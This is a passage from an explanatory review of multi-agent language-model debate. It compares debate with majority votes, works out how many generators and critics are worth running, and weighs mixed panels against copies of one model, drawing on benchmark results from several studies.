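| No right answer present | 15% | Finds the answer to 5% | +0.75 points |
| Vote already right | 75% | Damages 3% | −2.25 points |
| All questions | 100% | | +2.50 points |

The debate ends at 77.5% accuracy. The vote is right so often that a damage rate of 6.3% would wipe out the debate's gain. With the same recovery, discovery and damage rates, debate would make a stronger panel less accurate. If the vote were right on 95% of questions and the headroom were 3%, the debate would lose about 1.6 points.

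This identity holds by arithmetic for any debate, including one between agents that guess at random. It shows where a gain or loss came from, but not whether models can recognise a right answer.

### Can the agents recognise a right answer?

Zhao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, two small open-weight models. For each model, they took 50 saved debates on GPQA and 50 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. In every debate, some first answers were right and some were wrong. They kept those answers fixed and varied only what one agent read from its peers.

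The most informative test used a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning, matched for length and with every mention of the answer removed. For both models and both sets of questions, the odds of choosing the right answer were typically at least seven times as high after the model read the correct reasoning as after it read the incorrect reasoning. An agent that only counted answers would have shown no difference.

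In another test, agents read three messages backing the right answer, and their average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5%. This is weaker evidence that agents can recognize a right answer, since an agent that copied its peers would also improve.

The researchers then studied whole debates among four agents. Some panels used copies of the original model, and others used variants with small random changes to its weights. A majority vote decided the final answer, with the model acting as judge to break ties. A judge could improve the result without any debate, so they also applied the same voting procedure to the agents' first answers (round 0).

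Across four Qwen3-4B panels and five benchmarks, a plain vote on the first answers averaged 76.1% accuracy, and adding the judge raised it to only 76.5%. With the same vote and judge, accuracy was 78.3% after two exchanges and 78.5% after three, so the exchanges added about two points. But the debate was compared with a vote on only four answers, so this doesn't show that debate beats using the same number of model calls to vote on more answers.

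A separate comparison tested debate against a vote over 20 independent answers. Ordinary debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% after three exchanges, and the vote averaged 71.6%. Most of that 3.2-point lead came from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that subject, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points. Scores on the subject are also unstable, since debate averaged about 68% on it in five later reruns. With OLMo3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points on average but trailed by 3.0 on MATH-500.

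The gain identity shows where the improvement came from in another experiment. Zhao and colleagues formed panels of variants that solved different questions in a mathematics competition, then tested the panels on 300 MMLU-Redux questions. They chose the variants either with an answer key or by how often their answers agreed with those of the rest of the pool. The table's figures are percentages of the 300 questions.

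| Model and selection method | Vote | Headroom | Recovered | New | Damaged | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, agreement | 72.3 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer key | 75.3 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 76.7 |
| OLMo3-7B, agreement | 55.3 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 58.3 |
| OLMo3-7B, answer key | 54.0 | 15.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 56.3 |

In the first row, the debate recovered 16 outvoted answers, found two new ones and damaged six. All four panels gained mostly by recovering answers that some agent already had, but they recovered no more than half of their headroom.

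A debate can fail to beat the first vote even when a right answer is available. On MATH-500, all four OLMo3-7B panels had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom, but each ended less accurate than its own first vote. Across 20 combinations of Qwen3-4B panels and benchmarks, more headroom tended to go with larger gains, with a correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is automatic, because headroom and gain are both calculated by subtracting the same vote accuracy, so a vote accuracy that was low by chance would raise both.

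The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement with Choi and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary debates gained almost nothing over the vote with the older Qwen2.5-3B, as the martingale predicts, but did improve on it with Qwen3-4B. Neither team tested a frontier model from 2026, so it is uncertain how strongly debate moves current models towards correct answers.

### What the theory predicts for each choice

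When agents only count each other's answers, adding **generators** usually improves the vote and the chance that at least one answer is right, whether or not the agents then debate. More copies of one model also make the majority harder to change, so adding generators could improve the vote while making the debate less likely to change the result.

Extra critics help only if they recover more answers than they damage. If new answers are rare, the ratio of the recovery rate to the damage rate (*R*/*L*) must exceed the ratio of the vote's accuracy to the headroom (*V*/*H*). In the worked example, the recovery rate must be at least 7.5 times the damage rate. If the vote is 95% accurate and the headroom is 3%, it must be about 32 times the damage rate. One critic that can tell good reasoning from bad should therefore help more than several that follow the majority.

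Mixing model families should increase headroom if the models make different mistakes, but the result also depends on which models change more. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and another 40%, and both follow Choi's tally rule. If the stronger agent starts with a tally of 8 and the weaker one with a tally of 2, the weaker one changes more, and their average accuracy rises from 60% to 63% after one exchange. If the tallies are swapped, it falls to 57%. A mixed panel can therefore gain or lose accuracy even when no agent evaluates the reasoning.

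Extra rounds add nothing on average if agents only count how many of them hold each answer. If they can recognise good reasoning, most of the gain should come early, while some agent still holds the correct answer that was outvoted. In the Qwen3-4B panels, the headroom for recovering such answers shrank from 7.9 points at round 0 to 1.1 after five exchanges, so later rounds could add little.

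## How many generators and how many critics are worth running?

No experiment has found a single best number of generators or critics. Adding a generator makes it more likely that at least one proposes the right answer, while adding a critic makes it more likely that at least one objects to an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Most measured gains from adding agents are only a few percentage points, and using a better model sometimes improves results more.

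### What another generator adds

Suppose each generator has a 30% chance of getting a hard question right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* generators is right is 1 − 0.7^*n*, which is 66% for three, 83% for five and 97% for ten. Each new generator adds less than the one before. Real generators add even less because they tend to fail on the same questions. This overlap also limits how many independent votes they are equivalent to, no matter how many are run.

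More generators may also make a right answer more likely to appear without making the panel more likely to pick it. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, read 100 failed debates to see what had gone wrong. In 17% of them, a right answer had appeared during the debate but the final step missed it. In 65%, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions.

Critics can help pick an answer, but each critic adds one call per answer if it reviews the answers separately. With *n* generators and *m* critics, that makes *n* + *nm* calls. Five generators and one critic take ten calls, and a second critic adds five more. Four of those five calls could instead run two more generators and have the first critic review their answers.

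### One critic or three

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A critic with 60% recall rejects 120 of them. If its false-rejection rate is 10%, it also rejects 80 of the 800 right answers, so 120 of its 200 rejections, or 60%, are justified.

With two more critics that have the same rates, and errors that are independent across all three, the panel's recall and false-rejection rate depend on how many critics must object before it rejects an answer. If one objection is enough, the panel misses a wrong answer only when all three critics miss it, so recall rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The false-rejection rate also rises, to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, because a right answer passes only if all three accept it.

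| Critics and rule | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Rejections that are justified | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) | 60% | 90% |
| Three, any rejection counts | 187 (94%) | 217 (27%) | 46% | 98% |
| Three, majority decides | 130 (65%) | 22 (3%) | 85% | 92% |
| Three, all must reject | 43 (22%) | 1 (0.1%) | 98% | 84% |

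The majority rule mainly helps by removing almost three quarters of the false alarms. It barely improves recall, and can lower it when each critic misses most errors, for the same reason that Condorcet's juries become less accurate as they grow if each juror is usually wrong. If each critic catches only 40% of errors, a majority of three catches 35%.

If the three critics make identical errors, they always agree, and all three rules give the same result as one critic at three times the price. Real critics fall between this case and full independence. Suppose they give the same verdict on 40% of answers because they share a way of judging, and judge the rest independently. Their verdicts then correlate at 0.4 within the right answers and within the wrong ones, which is about the average correlation between Kohli's nine judges. Rejecting an answer when any critic rejects it now gives a recall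 of 80% and a false-rejection rate of 20%, while requiring a majority gives 63% and 6%.

Adding critics is least favourable when they share blind spots but not false alarms. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) describes a blind spot as the share *c* of errors that a whole family of critics cannot detect. If a share *α* of the original answers is wrong, at least *αc* of all answers will stay wrong however many of these critics check them. With *α* at 20% and *c* at 25%, that is 5% of all answers. A critic that catches 80% of the errors outside the blind spot catches 60% of errors overall. If any one rejection is enough to reject an answer, three such critics catch 74% of errors, compared with 94% if their misses were independent, and ten catch only 75%. If each critic also wrongly rejects about 10% of right answers, independently of the others, ten critics would reject 65%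 of right answers.

Whether critics should reject an answer by majority vote or whenever any one of them rejects it depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. Suppose ten generators try a hard question that each has a 10% chance of getting right, so on average one answer is right and nine are wrong. One critic from the example accepts an average of 0.9 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones, so only 20% of the answers it accepts are right. With three independent critics, a majority vote raises this to 23%, and rejecting an answer if any critic rejects it raises it to 56%. The stricter rule therefore suits a panel with many generators and mostly wrong answers, provided that losing some right ones is acceptable. If most answers are right to begin with, wrongly rejecting right answers does more harm, and a majority vote is safer.

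Proof checking often uses the strict rule because one real error invalidates a proof. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the system checks each proof *k* times and accepts it only if it passes every time. As *k* increases, recall tends to rise and the share of rejections that are justified tends to fall, as in the worked example.

A panel of three critics can stop reviewing an answer once the verdict is settled. If one rejection is enough to reject an answer (the strict rule), the panel can stop at the first rejection. If the majority decides, it can stop once two critics agree. In the worked example with independent errors, stopping early reduces the average number of reviews per answer from three to 2.5 under the strict rule and 2.2 under the majority rule.

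*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) takes this further by having the checker read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. The checker drops a proof as soon as it finds an error, so proofs with obvious errors need only one check, and only those that pass are read more closely. With *n* levels the maximum is 2^*n* − 1 checks, or seven for three levels. This was the most efficient and best-performing of the three methods the paper compares. Because each check covers a different portion of the proof, the checks may also be less likely to share errors.

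### Adding agents that do both jobs

Li and colleagues varied the number of agents in Du's version of debate from two to six. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on MATH competition problems and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures. Each test used 500 problems.

| Number of agents | Accuracy on MATH | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
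| 3 | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 70.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that more agents generally help, and accuracy did tend to rise as they added agents. But each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so most of the changes from one agent count to the next could be chance. On MathVista, the whole gain came from adding the sixth agent, and five agents did slightly worse than two. When the researchers lengthened the debates instead, accuracy barely changed, though it fell slightly on MATH after the first rounds.

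In Li and colleagues' main results, a plain majority vote over five answers from the same Llama model scored 56.8% on MATH. The five-agent debate scored 57.0% and took at least twice as many calls. The gain from extra agents may therefore come only from having more answers, and Li and colleagues attribute it to an "ensemble effect".

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison over a wider range. The researchers gave copies of Llama 3 8B different expert personas and had them debate StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose slightly as the number of agents went from one to ten, with three rounds of discussion. It fell slightly as the number of rounds went from one to ten with three agents, despite an unexplained jump at the tenth round. The researchers recommend adding agents rather than rounds.

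Neither experiment separates the number of generators from the number of critics, because every added agent does both jobs. In Kaesberg's default set-up, the first agent drafts an answer and the next reads it before writing. The researchers noticed that agents often just polished the first draft, so the later agents hardly act as generators. When every agent had to write its own answer before reading the others, accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points with the same number of agents. A panel of five may therefore have anywhere from one to five generators, depending on how many agents answer before seeing another's draft.

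Kaesberg and colleagues also tried adding a critic at the end, asking agents to challenge the panel's final answer and propose a better one. The agents challenged 75% of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted using another model. But the challenges did not improve the panel's own answers, and on the reasoning tasks they made about 3% of the challenged answers worse.

### Adding only critics

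*Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) varies the two counts separately. A generator writes several candidate answers, and each verifier checks one aspect of every candidate and approves or rejects it. The candidate with the most approvals wins. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of verifiers, by up to 10% for large generators and up to 20% for small ones, even when the verifiers were weaker models than the generator. These gains are relative to using no verifiers, so they include the benefit of having any check at all.

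*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also varied both and found that adding candidate answers tended to help more than adding verifiers, but only with a good way of combining the verifiers' scores. With simple averaging, accuracy stopped improving even as the system generated more candidates. Weaver, the paper's method, gives more weight to verifiers it estimates to be more accurate, and its accuracy kept improving as both counts grew. So the value of adding another generator depends partly on the critics that judge its answers.

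In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) measured how many more errors each extra review finds. They used GPT-4.1 to insert contradictions into 257 AI conference papers, making 1,164 faulty versions with one contradiction each. Their review system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, reviewed each version between one and six times. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether any of the reviews had caught the contradiction.

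| | One review | Four reviews | Four reviews, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contradictions | 28.3% | 41.0% | 74% |
| Contradictions in a paper's main claims | 60.8% | 73.4% | 98% |

The last column shows what four reviews would catch if every contradiction were equally easy to find and the reviews made independent errors. Across all contradictions, four real reviews found only about as many as 1.6 independent reviews would have. This is partly because nearly every review missed the contradictions in minor details, and partly because reviews from the same model repeated its oversights.

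The second review usually improved detection the most, but detection was still rising at six reviews. This supports using more critics when a missed error would do serious harm. However, the experiment didn't count false alarms, and it counted an error as detected if any single review found it, which is the rule that produces the most false alarms. When authors tried the system on their own manuscripts, they disagreed most with the weaknesses it listed. The inserted errors were also probably easier to find than natural ones. When the system reviewed 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, it raised a similar problem in only 26%.

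### Can several critics be one model with different instructions?

The simplest way to get five critics is to run one model five times with different instructions. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting. The critics had to accept or reject each of 195 candidate answers to 58 hard competition problems, with one right and two or three wrong answers per problem.

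All five agents were the same model, but each had a different job:

- One checked the algebra and formal consistency.
- One checked whether the theorems applied.
- One solved the problem independently.
- One tested boundary cases and whether the answer was optimal.
- One cross-checked the result with numbers or symbols.

Each agent could judge the answer supported, refuted, or neither, so an agent that was unsure did not have to call it refuted. In every round, agents saw the vote tally and the open disagreements, and each had to answer an opposing claim and run a new check. The debate could end after two rounds if the agents were unanimous, and otherwise ran for up to five. An answer was accepted if at least three agents judged it supported. The table gives averages over three runs.

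| | Single judge | Five-role debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Accepted answers that were right | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Problems with every candidate judged correctly, of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Model calls per candidate | 1 | 10 to 25 |

Both kinds of error fell, which could not happen just by making the judge stricter or more lenient. Repeated voting doesn't fully explain the result either. A majority vote of five independent judges, each with the single judge's error rates, would accept about six wrong answers and reject 26 or 27 right ones. The debate did better than that, and a vote among copies of the same judge would probably do worse, because copies tend to make the same errors.

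It is uncertain whether the gain came from having five roles. Each agent had to restate the claim, list ways it could fail and run its own check, so each did more work than the single judge. Cheng and colleagues did not test a single judge with those instructions or with a higher reasoning setting. They also did not test a vote with the same number of calls. The single judge was also a weak baseline, since it was right about 73% of the candidates and rejecting all of them would have been right about 70%.

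In the Weaver experiments, adding different verifier models worked better than taking several judgements from one model by varying its prompt or randomness, although the two approaches could be combined. This is consistent with the result from *VeRA*, because rewording a prompt requests the same judgement again, while solving a problem from scratch and testing its boundary cases are different tasks that can expose different errors. If only one good model is available, giving its copies different checks is therefore more promising than asking them all the same question.

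### When is one better model worth more?

In Teo and colleagues' experiment, one better reviewer caught far more contradictions than several weaker ones combined. Two older systems that each combine three to five reviews caught 6.5% and 6.0% of the contradictions, while a single review from the new system caught 28.3%. The older systems ran on GPT models. When the researchers replaced the GPT model in the simplest baseline with Claude Sonnet 4 and stopped cutting long papers short, its detection rate rose from 6.4% to 16.4%. The rest of the gain came from the new system's design, which has the model outline and annotate the paper before reviewing it.

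Li and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for generators. Across seven text benchmarks, one answer from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.2%, and a debate among three copies raised this to 60.0%. One answer from Qwen2.5-14B, a model twice the size, averaged 65.3%. Switching to the larger model therefore raised the average about four times as much as debate did, and one call to it should also cost less than six or more calls to the smaller one. But a larger model did not help on six benchmarks with images, where InternVL3-8B averaged 49.7% alone and 50.9% in debate, while the 14B version averaged 49.4% alone.

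Pavlíček and colleagues compared the options directly on their 300 fact-checking claims, giving every procedure the same evidence. A single judge could say that a claim was supported or refuted, or that the evidence was conflicting or insufficient. The "hearing" in the table is their procedure with two proposing agents and an auditor.

| Procedure | Right verdicts, of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
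|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Vote over five readings, 9B | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Hearing alone, 9B in every role | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge, overruled when the hearing reached a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

The vote and the combination of judge and hearing each scored about three points higher than the single judge and used around five times as many tokens. These gains are small, given that changing only the order of the evidence changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of claims. The hearing did badly alone because it reached no verdict on almost half of the claims. It worked better as a second opinion, but it overturned seven of the judge's 186 right verdicts.

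The 27B judge did ten points worse than the 9B judge. When it gave a verdict, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%), but it called the evidence insufficient on 151 claims, against 93 for the 9B judge. In one case, a passage described the sentencing of two people for throwing bacon at a mosque. The 27B judge did not confirm the claim because the passage left out their names, while the 9B judge accepted it, as the human annotators had. The researchers had developed the prompt on the 9B model, and they ran compressed versions of all the models with reasoning switched off, so a better prompt might reverse the ranking. The result does show that a larger model can be a worse critic until someone adjusts how strict it is.

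Pavlíček and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) that used multiple-choice questions. Every arrangement of an 8B model, including debates and votes, scored below a single answer from the 70B model of the same family. The questions tested what the models knew, and copies of a small model can't supply knowledge that it lacks. The claims that Pavlíček and colleagues tested came with evidence, so knowledge mattered less and how readily a model reached a verdict mattered more.

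The broadest evidence comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, covering three model families, six benchmarks and five structures, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. When a single agent's accuracy was above about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve performance and often reduced it. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of further tests on two sets of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

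*PACE* (2026) gives three reasons for caution about the 45% figure. First, gains shrink as single-agent scores approach 100% because there is less room to improve. Second, the tasks with high and low single-agent scores come from different benchmarks, so the kind of task may matter more than the score. Third, a team may look better at low scores only because it uses more computation. The lack of room to improve can explain small gains but not losses. Losses are easier to explain by right answers being changed to wrong ones, because an agent that is usually right has more right answers to lose. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, and their full model explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

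The 45% rule also comes from agents that use tools to complete tasks, not from checking finished answers. In *VeRA*, the single judge's accuracy was well above 45%, and debate still improved on it by about 15 points, although that judge was hardly better than rejecting everything. Raw accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of how much a panel could help.

Two other experiments with tool-using agents came to different conclusions. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared one agent with a team of three (a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser) in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Both systems had the same limit on how much they could write. Yang and Shi recommend the single agent as the default for such work. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that teams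 of small models could beat much larger single models on tasks such as looking up facts and solving mathematics problems, even when the large model had the same tools.

Those small teams depended mainly on the coordinator to succeed. Using a more capable coordinator and letting it reason at length improved results most, while letting the other agents reason helped little or did harm. In Pavlíček's hearings, the auditor's model also mattered far more than the proposers'. If the budget allows one carefully chosen model, both results favour giving it the role that decides the answer. Pavlíček's result with a larger judge is a reason to choose that model for its measured accuracy in the role rather than its size.

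## Does a mixed panel debate better than copies of one model?

Debate in a mixed panel usually gives better answers than the panel's average member gives alone. There is little evidence that it beats the panel's best member alone, or a debate among copies of that member. The largest reported gains come from an early experiment with models from 2023 and a 2026 experiment in which the added model was probably much stronger than the others.

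### The early case for mixing

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2024), in *ReConcile*, had ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 discuss questions. The models give answers with confidence levels and try to convince one another, and a vote weighted by confidence decides the final answer. Across seven benchmarks covering common sense, mathematics, logic and whether one sentence follows from another, *ReConcile* beat both self-consistency and Du's debate when these used the same underlying models.

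The method differs from Du's in several ways, so that result alone doesn't show that mixing models helped. But when Chen and colleagues examined the parts of the method separately, using different models contributed the most. Each model also became more accurate through the discussion.

*Diversity of Thought Elicits Stronger Reasoning Capabilities in Multi-Agent Debate Frameworks* (Hegazy, 2024) made a more direct comparison on GSM8K. Three mid-sized models answered, and a separate copy of Gemini-Pro summarised their responses for the next round. Alone, Gemini-Pro scored 78%, Mixtral 8x7B 70% and PaLM 2-M 64%. After four rounds of debate, the mixed panel reached 91%, while three copies of Gemini-Pro reached 82%.

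Voting alone would probably not explain the 91%. If the three models' errors were independent, at least two models would be right on about 79% of problems. Using Gemini-Pro's answer whenever all three disagreed would raise the vote's accuracy to 88% at most, and real models share errors, which would usually lower both figures. So some agents probably switched to correct answers that a vote would have missed. Hegazy doesn't give the number of problems behind each score, so it is hard to know how much of the nine-point lead over copies is chance. Two of the three models came from Google, so "diverse" here means different architectures but not always different developers.

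Hegazy's other panels improved too. A panel of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 scored 94% on ASDiv, a set of elementary-school word problems, while the best of the three scored 89% alone. On GSM8K, a panel of three 7-billion-parameter models improved by 17% over four rounds, and a panel of even smaller models improved by 10%. There is no debate among copies of one model to compare these panels with, so the gains could come from debating rather than from mixing models.

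Researchers later re-tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. Even with more computation, the methods did not reliably beat one model reasoning step by step or a vote over one model's repeated answers. Mixing models improved the methods significantly and was the most promising change to debate, but it remained unclear which alternatives mixed debate can beat.

### Average member, best member, or copies of the best

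Papers report that a mixed panel "improves accuracy" when they mean quite different comparisons. Hegazy's GSM8K result can serve as an example of all three:

- **The average member** scored 71%, so the mixed panel's 91% is a gain of 20 points. This is an easy test, because anyone who knows which member is best could simply use that one.
- **The best member**, Gemini-Pro, scored 78%, which leaves a gain of 13 points. This comparison shows whether the panel is worth running at all.
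- **Three copies of the best member** scored 82% in debate, which leaves a gain of 9 points. Only this comparison separates the effect of mixing from the effect of debating.

The mixed panel and the copies should also be compared at equal cost, which an equal number of calls doesn't guarantee. Suppose the best model costs $10 per thousand answers and the other two cost $1 each. One round of answers to a thousand questions then costs $12 from the mixed panel and $30 from three copies of the best model. Since $12 buys little more than one answer per question from the best model, a panel with cheap extra members should mainly be tested against its best member alone. If all the members cost about the same, copies of the best one are the fairer comparison.

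### Replacing one agent with a different model

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, studied how a different model changes the other agents' revisions during debate. They started with three copies of one model, then swapped one for a different model and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The agents answered and then had four exchanges, counted as five rounds in total. The researchers ran every panel three times, on 262 hard problems from MATH-500 or 1,319 problems from GSM8K.

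A revision is corrective if it ends in the right answer and harmful if it ends in a wrong one. The table gives revisions in the first exchange as a percentage of all answers, and harmful revisions as a percentage of revisions.

| Original model and test | Third agent | Corrective revisions | Harmful revisions | Harmful share | Accuracy, round 0 | Accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
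| Llama-3.1-70B, hard MATH | Another copy | 1.3% | 11.0% | 89% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard MATH | gpt-oss-120b | 27.3% | 14.8% | 35% | 43.8% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard MATH | Another copy | 4.7% | 13.2% | 74% | 75.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard MATH | gpt-oss-120b | 8.5% | 12.1% | 59% | 75.9% | 81.4% |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | Another copy | 6.1% | 32.0% | 84% | 41.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 10.8% | 32.1% | 75% | 42.5% | 43.7% |

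Debating with copies of itself made Llama-3.1-70B slightly worse, while debating with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, raised its score from 44% to 71%. Nearly all of that gain came in the first exchange. By the last round, GPT-4.1 and the small Llama model scored 6.6 and 3.6 points higher when debating a different model than when debating copies. A deliberately misleading peer removed the benefit in all three settings.

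The fall in the harmful share from 89% to 35% is easy to misread. Harmful revisions became slightly more common with gpt-oss-120b in the panel, and their share fell because corrective revisions became about twenty times as common. Many harmful revisions also cost no accuracy, since they replaced one wrong answer with another. Among the Llama-3.1-70B copies, accuracy fell by 2.3 points in the first exchange even though 1.3% of answers became right, so agents must have abandoned right answers in about 3.6% of cases. The other two thirds of their harmful revisions started from an answer that was already wrong. (These figures are approximate, because the revision counts leave out answers that the grading program couldn't read.)

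**How strong was the added model?** The accuracy figures seem to cover only the two original agents, because round 0 accuracy stayed at about 44% when gpt-oss-120b joined. Nilayam and colleagues don't report how well gpt-oss-120b does alone, but it and one Llama agent averaged 76.3% after the first exchange in a related panel with a misleading third agent. If gpt-oss-120b was at least as accurate there as the Llama agent, it was right at least 76.3% of the time, compared with 44% for the Llama agents before debate and 71% after debating with it.

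So the Llama agents may have improved because they had a stronger peer, whatever its family. In the first exchange, they corrected about half of their wrong answers and changed very few right ones to wrong. Copying gpt-oss-120b half the time, without judging its answers, could produce much the same result, because a much stronger model is seldom wrong on problems that a weaker one gets right. To separate the effect of strength from that of family, the experiment would need a panel with a Llama-family model as strong as gpt-oss-120b.

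The GPT-4.1 result is even weaker evidence about mixing developers, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. By the same reasoning, gpt-oss-120b scored at least 80.7% in a related panel with GPT-4.1, so it was probably the stronger model. Gemma 2B's accuracy on its own is also missing, so its effect on the small Llama model is ambiguous in the same way.

The copies were also a weak baseline for the mixed panels. The researchers turned off random variation as far as each model allowed, so copies of one model probably gave very similar first answers, which left little to debate. Llama-3.1-70B agents revised only 12% of their answers when debating with copies. The copies might have done better with more varied first answers.

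### Mixed panels of three, five and seven

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) includes enough scores to make all three comparisons. The mixed panels combined Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, small models from three developers. Each model also debated with copies of itself and, separately, answered alone. The researchers used 100 questions each from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, StrategyQA and CUAD (yes-or-no questions about contracts), and ran every set-up five times.

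Each panel in the table had three members, and the debate ended after the first round that ended with a majority for one answer. Qwen2.5-7B was the best single model on all four tests.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | CUAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member alone | 65.3% | 43.6% | 65.9% | 68.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 71.6% | 51.4% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 66.9% |
| Mixed debate | 73.0% | 50.2% | 70.2% | 69.8% | 65.8% |
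| Debate among three copies of Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 53.8% | 68.8% | 71.0% | 67.0% |

The mixed debate beat its average member by about five points but finished about one point behind both Qwen2.5-7B alone and a panel of its copies. With five and seven agents, the mixed panels trailed the copies by 0.7 points. With 100 questions per test, gaps this small could be chance, so they are best treated as ties.

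The mixed panel generated more tokens, though, about 870 per question compared with 560 for the Qwen copies. Much of the difference probably comes from the other two models, whose own debates ran longer than Qwen's.

Two features of the procedure may have worsened the results of all the debates. The agents spoke in turn, as in Kaesberg's default set-up, so only the first one answered independently. They also had to keep each contribution to five sentences. These constraints could explain why even a debate among copies of Qwen2.5-7B did worse than a single Qwen answer on StrategyQA and CUAD.

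Mixing has a clearer advantage for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Three copies of a model chosen at random from the three would average 62.3% accuracy, ranging from 57.2% for Phi-4-mini to 67.0% for Qwen. The mixed panel scored 65.8%, close to Qwen's result, without requiring the user to pick the right model. A small test on labelled questions would also have identified Qwen, and would cost less in the long run.

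### Debating whether an answer is correct

In both of those experiments the agents answered questions themselves. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had agents judge whether another model's answer was correct, which is closer to a reviewing critic's job. Three agents gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised for up to five rounds. The debate stopped when they all agreed, and if they never did, the majority verdict was used. Each panel made 64,824 judgements across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning.

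| Panel | Accuracy of each member alone | Accuracy of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 87.8%, 86.0%, 76.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.0%, 81.8%, 79.9% | 83.9% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 87.6% | 86.9% |

No panel beat its strongest member. The copies lost less than the mixed panels in this table, although three other panels of copies, all of weaker models, lost 0.8 to 2.6 points. All members of the first panel are Qwen models, so it doesn't test mixing developers, although Laddha and colleagues call it a mix of architectures. Three more mixed panels, each including Phi-4-mini, had to run with half the token limit. They scored 1.8 to 4.9 points below what their best member scored at the full limit, though the lower limit may explain some of that gap.

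Laddha and colleagues traced part of the damage to persuasion. When copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, wrong peers persuaded an agent with the right verdict to switch in 35% to 40% of cases. They suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to examine in each other's work, so a mistake stated confidently spreads easily.

The judges in this experiment also saw the reference answer, sometimes with a full worked solution. They mostly had to compare an answer with the correct one, so another model's perspective had less to add. The result is therefore strong evidence against running a debate when a reference answer exists, but weaker evidence about using debate to check answers when there isn't one.

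Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the official verdicts. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, four of the best judges agreed with the official verdict on between 87.8% and 88.0% of answers when they replied with a single word. Such similar scores on an easy task with the answer provided suggest that the program producing the verdicts may have misread some answers. That would lower every score, but it wouldn't easily explain why debates did worse than their best members.

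### Which gains survive

The next table gives the mixed panel's lead in percentage points under each comparison. A minus sign means that the mixed panel did worse.

| Mixed panel | Against its average member | Against its best member | Against copies of its best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegazy, GSM8K | +20.3 | +13.0 | +9.0 |
| Hegazy, ASDiv | +8.7 | +5.0 | Not reported |
| Bilgin and colleagues, three agents, four tests | +4.9 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
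| Laddha and colleagues, three Qwen models | +1.0 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
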